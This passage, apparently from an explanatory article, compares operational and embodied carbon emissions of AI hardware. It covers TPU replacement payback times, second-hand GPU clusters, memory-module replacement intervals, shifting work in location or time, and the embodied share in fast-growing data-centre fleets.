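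Model A uses 0.42 kWh and model B uses 0.43 kWh, so model A has lower operational emissions on any grid. But model A occupies the TPU for 20% longer. At 13.2 g of embodied emissions per hour, model A's share is 15.8 g and model B's is 13.2 g.

| Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | A, electricity only (g) | B, electricity only (g) | A, total (g) | B, total (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 | 144.9 | 148.4 | 160.7 | 161.5 |
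| 94 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| 21.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 | 22.5 |

Below about 260 g/kWh, model B has the lower total. A mixture-of-experts model could resemble model A. It uses only some of its parameters for each token but has to keep all of them in memory, so it may occupy many accelerators while drawing modest power from each.

Such reversals are possible only when the models use similar amounts of energy. If one model uses twice as much energy as another but draws only 23% more power, it must also take longer, so its operational and embodied emissions are both higher.

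### Replacing a machine

A new machine that does the same work with less electricity lowers operational emissions, but making it causes emissions first. The payback time is how long the company has to run the new machine before the savings make up for its manufacture:

Payback time = new machine's embodied emissions ÷ yearly operational saving

The old machine's embodied emissions are a sunk cost, so they don't enter the calculation.

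For example, Schneider and colleagues found that across Google's data centres, the TPU v5e used 2.16 kWh per 10¹⁸ operations and the v6e used 0.86 kWh. A v6e performs about 3,040 × 10¹⁸ operations a year, the same number as 4.7 v5es, so replacing those v5es with one v6e saves about 3,950 kWh a year. Making and transporting the v6e and its share of the host causes 583 kg of emissions. The calculation leaves out the building, which Google already has.

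At 345 g/kWh, the saving is about 1,360 kg a year, which offsets the v6e's manufacturing emissions in five months. On France's grid, at 21.7 g/kWh, the saving is only 86 kg a year, so offsetting the manufacturing emissions takes 6.8 years, longer than the six years Google expects the machine to last.

The saving also depends on the workload. When Schneider and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning task on both machines, the v6e took 2.31 seconds per step instead of 5.67 but drew 83% more power, so it used only 26% less electricity per step, compared with 60% less across the fleet. A TPU that ran this task nonstop would save about 1,200 kWh a year.

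| Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Payback, average work in Google's fleet | Payback, fine-tuning task |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (coal-heavy grid) | 3 months | 10 months |
| 345 (Google's 2024 average) | 5 months | 17 months |
| 94 (the same, market-based) | 19 months | 5 years |
| 21.7 (France) | 6.8 years | 22 years |

Counting only operational emissions would make the v6e look like the better choice in every row, because it always uses less electricity for the same work. That conclusion is right on a coal-heavy grid but wrong in France. The two middle rows describe the same machines on the same grids, so the difference in accounting method alone more than triples the payback time.

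According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), operational emissions per computation fell by a factor of only 1.1 from the TPU v4 to the v5p, but by about 3.7 from the v5p to Ironwood. At 345 g/kWh, an Ironwood chip that replaces a v5p would save enough operational emissions to offset its embodied emissions in roughly two months. A v5p that replaces a v4 would take about five years using the factor of 1.1, or three years using the slightly larger gain in the 2025 assessment.

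These break-even times assume that the company switches off the old machines. If it uses them for other work or sells them, they keep using electricity. Total emissions might still fall if someone else uses the old machines instead of buying new ones, but that depends on how efficiently the old machines run.

### Giving old GPUs a second life

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by building a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s, a GPU from 2017, entirely from second-hand parts and using it to serve language models for a year. Such a cluster cost about $22,000 to assemble at March 2026 prices, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s.

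One model they tested was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which is far too large for the 16 GB of memory on one V100. The team therefore divided its layers among many GPUs, each passing its results to the next. On a workload with long prompts and short answers, the 128 V100s processed about 1,500 tokens a second, while eight B200s processed about 37,000.

The team calculated the V100s' emissions in two ways. The "extended" treatment spreads all the GPUs' manufacturing emissions over a five-year second life and adds 10% for spare GPUs. The "zero embodied" treatment counts only electricity, on the grounds that the GPUs would otherwise have gone to landfill.

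| Emissions per million tokens, 70B model (g) | Eight B200s | Eight H100s | 128 V100s, extended | 128 V100s, zero embodied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's average grid (584 g/kWh) | 24.6 | 32.7 | 1,015 | 985 |
| US grid (393 g/kWh) | 15.3 | 20.3 | 639 | 610 |
| Brazil's grid (97 g/kWh) | 4.3 | 5.7 | 194 | 165 |
| Chinese wind farm (10 g/kWh) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 46 | 17 |

(The US results correspond to about 361 g/kWh rather than the listed 393, but this hardly affects the comparison.)

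The V100s emit more than the B200s in every row under either treatment. On China's grid, they emit about 40 times as much. Even on wind power and with no manufacturing emissions assigned to them, they emit 28 times as much. The gap is smaller for short prompts with long answers, at about 16 times on China's grid, but the conclusion is the same.

The study probably underestimates the new systems' manufacturing emissions, because it counts only the GPU chips, their memory and 150 kg for the rest of each server. Using EcoLogits' figure of 7,884 kg for a server with eight GPUs would raise the B200s' total on wind power to about 1.8 g, still far below the V100s' 17 g. For a model this large, better data on embodied emissions wouldn't make the second-hand cluster the lower-emission option.

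With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, embodied emissions do change the conclusion, at least for long prompts on wind power. An H100 emits 0.11 g per million tokens. The V100 cluster emits 0.31 g under the extended treatment, nearly three times as much, but matches the H100 at 0.11 g under the zero embodied treatment. If the H100's share of manufacturing emissions were as large as EcoLogits assumes, its total would rise to about 0.26 g, and the V100 cluster would emit less than the H100 under the zero embodied treatment.

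Counting zero embodied emissions is the better choice for someone deciding whether to buy used GPUs that would otherwise go to landfill, since buying them causes no new manufacturing. The extended treatment assigns all of a chip's manufacturing emissions to the second owner, even though the first owner used it for about three years. If both owners report their emissions, they count some of the manufacturing emissions twice. A fairer split for a published footprint would assign only part of them to the second owner.

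The electricity figures also need checking. The results imply that each V100 draws only about 60 watts before cooling, a fifth of its 300-watt rating, while each H100 draws about 60% of its 700-watt rating. If the V100s also ran at 60% of their rating, their electricity emissions would triple. Running the 8B model on V100s with wind power would then emit about 0.34 g per million tokens, and the H100 would again have lower emissions.

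### Replacing parts that slow down with age

Companies can also replace individual parts of a server. Thapa Magar and Thakkar (2026), in *Sustainable Processing-in-DRAM Integration and Replacement for Transformer Inference Servers*, modelled memory modules with built-in computing circuits. These circuits do some of a model's arithmetic where the data is stored, which saves the energy of moving the data to a GPU and back.

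In their simulation, the modules take 11.5% longer each year to do the same work, so they use more electricity. Replacing them restores the original speed but adds manufacturing emissions. The researchers compared replacement intervals of one to ten years to find which gave the lowest total emissions over a ten-year period. They used a grid carbon intensity of 269 g/kWh for Virginia.

| Module design | Best interval, most carbon-intensive workload | Best interval, least carbon-intensive workload |
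|---|---|---|
| ATRIA | 2 years | 10 years |
| TransPIM | 4 years | 10 years |
| PRIMATE | 10 years | 10 years |
| NeuPIMs | 4 years (10 in a server with eight H100s) | 10 years |
| AttAcc and AttenPIM | 10 years | 10 years |

An interval of ten years means never replacing the modules within the period. Counting only electricity would have made one year the best interval in every case, because new modules always use less electricity. Including manufacturing emissions therefore changes the best interval, even though the modules account for at most about 2.5% of the server's embodied emissions.

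The exact intervals are less reliable than this general result. With an annual slowdown of 11.5%, the modules take about 2.7 times as long by the tenth year, and the researchers didn't test other rates or other grids. The replacement is also an identical module, with no improvement in design.

The researchers never replace the processors and GPUs in their model because they assume that the embodied emissions of new ones would far outweigh any operational benefit. That may be true when replacement only reverses the 6% yearly slowdown they assume for those parts. It isn't a general rule for GPUs, because a more efficient successor can offset its embodied emissions within months, as the v6e does at 345 g/kWh.

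### Moving work to cleaner power

Electricity emissions vary so much by location that moving a workload can seem to eliminate most of its footprint. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* estimates that the same workload can cause up to 24 times as many emissions on one grid as on another. It puts grid emissions above 600 g/kWh in Indonesia, India and Malaysia, and below 30 g/kWh in Norway and Sweden.

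Moving work to a site with cleaner electricity reduces only operational emissions. Suppose the same TPU v6e could run on electricity at 600 or 25 g/kWh, a 24-fold difference. Adding the chip's 44 g/kWh of embodied emissions gives 644 and 69 g/kWh, about a ninefold difference. Leaving out embodied emissions therefore doesn't change which site is better, but it overstates the cleaner site's relative advantage.

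Counting embodied emissions can change the choice of grid if the move requires new machines. A v6e uses about 2,620 kWh a year, so moving its work from a 345 g/kWh grid to France's saves about 850 kg a year. If the company has to buy a new v6e and house it in a new building, those savings take about ten months to offset the 692 kg of embodied emissions. Moving from a 60 g/kWh grid would save only 100 kg a year and take nearly seven years to offset them, though both moves look beneficial when only operational emissions are counted.

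A company can also keep work where it is and wait for cleaner electricity. West and colleagues simulated this for seven scientific computing jobs, such as analysing genomes and satellite images, and found that shifting them in time could cut operational emissions by over 80%. They describe their results as an upper bound because they assumed perfect forecasts and unlimited machines.

One of the jobs caused about 4,240 g of emissions from electricity and 118 g from making the processors, the only hardware the study counts. If shifting cut the electricity emissions by 80%, the job's total would fall by 78% and the embodied share would rise from 3% to 12%. For a job that uses machines the company already has, the embodied emissions barely affect the case for waiting.

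Assuming unlimited machines is a bigger problem, because a company that runs its work only in clean hours may need more hardware. Suppose a task keeps one v6e busy all day on electricity that averages 345 g/kWh. The company could instead buy a second v6e, run both during the cleaner half of the day at 310 g/kWh, and switch them off for the rest.

| Yearly emissions (kg) | One TPU, all day | Two TPUs, cleaner half of the day |
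|---|---|---|
| Operational | 904 | 812 |
| Embodied | 115 | 231 |
| **Total** | **1,019** | **1,043** |

In this example, buying a second TPU so that the work can run only in cleaner hours cuts operational emissions by 10% but raises the total by 2%, because the extra TPU doubles the embodied emissions per kilowatt-hour. The purchase lowers the total only if electricity in those hours is at least 44 g/kWh below the all-day average. Leaving the machines on while they wait for cleaner hours would raise the total further, since an idle TPU machine draws about 60% of its average power.

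If a company already has spare machines for busy periods, it can delay flexible work and run it on those machines when electricity is cleaner. Because this requires no new hardware, an estimate of operational emissions is enough to decide when to run the work.

### Adding up a growing fleet

Embodied emissions matter most in yearly totals for a company or industry that is buying hardware quickly. All of a new machine's manufacturing emissions occur before it is first used, but most of its electricity emissions come in later years.

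Suppose a company starts the year with 100,000 TPU v6es and ends it with 200,000, adding them at a steady rate and retiring none, so that an average of 150,000 run during the year. Using Google's 2023 factors, their operational emissions are about 54,000 tonnes by the market-based method, or 144,000 tonnes by the location-based method. Making the 100,000 new TPUs and their share of the hosts and buildings emits 69,200 tonnes.

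Manufacturing therefore accounts for about 56% of the year's market-based emissions and 32% of its location-based emissions. Over the machines' six-year lives, those shares are only 24% and 11%. The table shows how the yearly share depends on growth.

| Growth in the fleet during the year | Embodied share, market-based | Embodied share, location-based |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 44% | 22% |
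| 100% | 56% | 32% |
| 200% | 66% | 42% |

The 692 kg for each TPU includes only six years' worth of the embodied emissions from new buildings, which last twenty years. If the company counted those buildings in full, as in a corporate inventory, the embodied shares for the doubling fleet would rise to about 64% and 40%.

The yearly share describes the emissions the company caused that year, while the lifetime share is the right one for a query's footprint. An analyst who used the 11% lifetime share to add embodied emissions to a fleet's yearly electricity emissions would miss much of the manufacturing emissions in a year of rapid growth.

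*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) found published estimates of emissions from the world's data centres around 2020 that ranged from 38 to 330 million tonnes, partly because they used different boundaries and only some included embodied emissions. The study uses 220 million tonnes as its starting point for AI, treating data centres as a proxy for the AI sector.

*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) locates individual AI data centres and combines their electricity use with the emissions of the local grid and any power plants on site. This estimates operational emissions much better than applying a world average, but the inventory covers only the data centres' operations, so it can't show the emissions from a surge in server manufacturing.

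#### Vanderbauwhede's scenarios

*Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) includes both operational and embodied emissions in projections based on growth scenarios from the International Energy Agency and the consultancy McKinsey. The embodied part covers servers, data centre buildings and their cooling systems, but not the power supplies, networks and roads that serve them. Earlier work with the same model used a fixed embodied figure for each server, while the new version changes that figure over time to follow hardware trends.

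For the IEA scenarios, the model assumes that servers last three years and that data centres use electricity with the world's average carbon intensity, which is falling by about 2.5% a year. It also assumes that demand follows an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then levelling off.

In the summary *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, Vanderbauwhede reports that data centres used about 250 TWh of electricity in 2020 and that the IEA scenarios reach roughly 750 to 1,750 TWh a year by 2035. Total emissions rise from about 150 million tonnes in 2020 to between 350 and 1,250 million tonnes in 2035. In the worst of all his scenarios, data centres would use up the entire global carbon budget by 2040, and their embodied emissions would be of the same order as their operational ones.

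The high estimate for 2035, 1,250 million tonnes, combines the IEA's scenario with the fastest growth in demand, Lift-Off, with a high estimate of how quickly embodied emissions grow. If the world's average carbon intensity falls by 2.5% a year from about 450 g/kWh in 2025, it will be about 350 g/kWh in 2035. At that rate, 1,750 TWh would cause roughly 610 million tonnes of operational emissions, so about half of the total would come from manufacturing and construction. In the low estimate, about a quarter of the 350 million tonnes would be embodied.

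Counting only operational emissions would therefore miss about half of the emissions in the highest scenario. It would also understate the gap between the scenarios, because the highest has about 3.6 times the total emissions of the lowest but only about 2.3 times the operational emissions.

The three-year lifetime has a large effect on these results. Vanderbauwhede calls it conservative, saying that companies replace GPU servers after 1.5 to 2 years. In a fleet of constant size, extending the lifetime from three years to the six that Google assumes would halve the number of servers manufactured each year. The reduction would be smaller in a fast-growing fleet, because many new servers add capacity instead of replacing old ones.

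The totals also include non-AI computing, despite the paper's title, because the IEA scenarios cover electricity use by all data centres. Ordinary servers have different embodied emissions and lifetimes from AI servers, which adds to the uncertainty.

Vanderbauwhede points out that companies have to build data centres and expand chip factories before demand for AI arrives. If demand then falls short, idle servers will use less electricity than planned, but the emissions from making them will already have occurred. A forecast that counts only electricity would greatly understate the emissions from a failed expansion.

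Cleaner electricity would raise the embodied share further. In *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, Allianz Trade expects that if power sectors decarbonise ambitiously, purchased electricity will fall from more than 70% of AI's footprint today to around half by 2030, and embodied emissions will approach 50%. Embodied emissions reach 50% of the TPU v6e's lifetime total only at its break-even carbon intensity of 44 g/kWh, but in a fleet that doubled in a year, they would reach 50% of that year's total at about 176 g/kWh.
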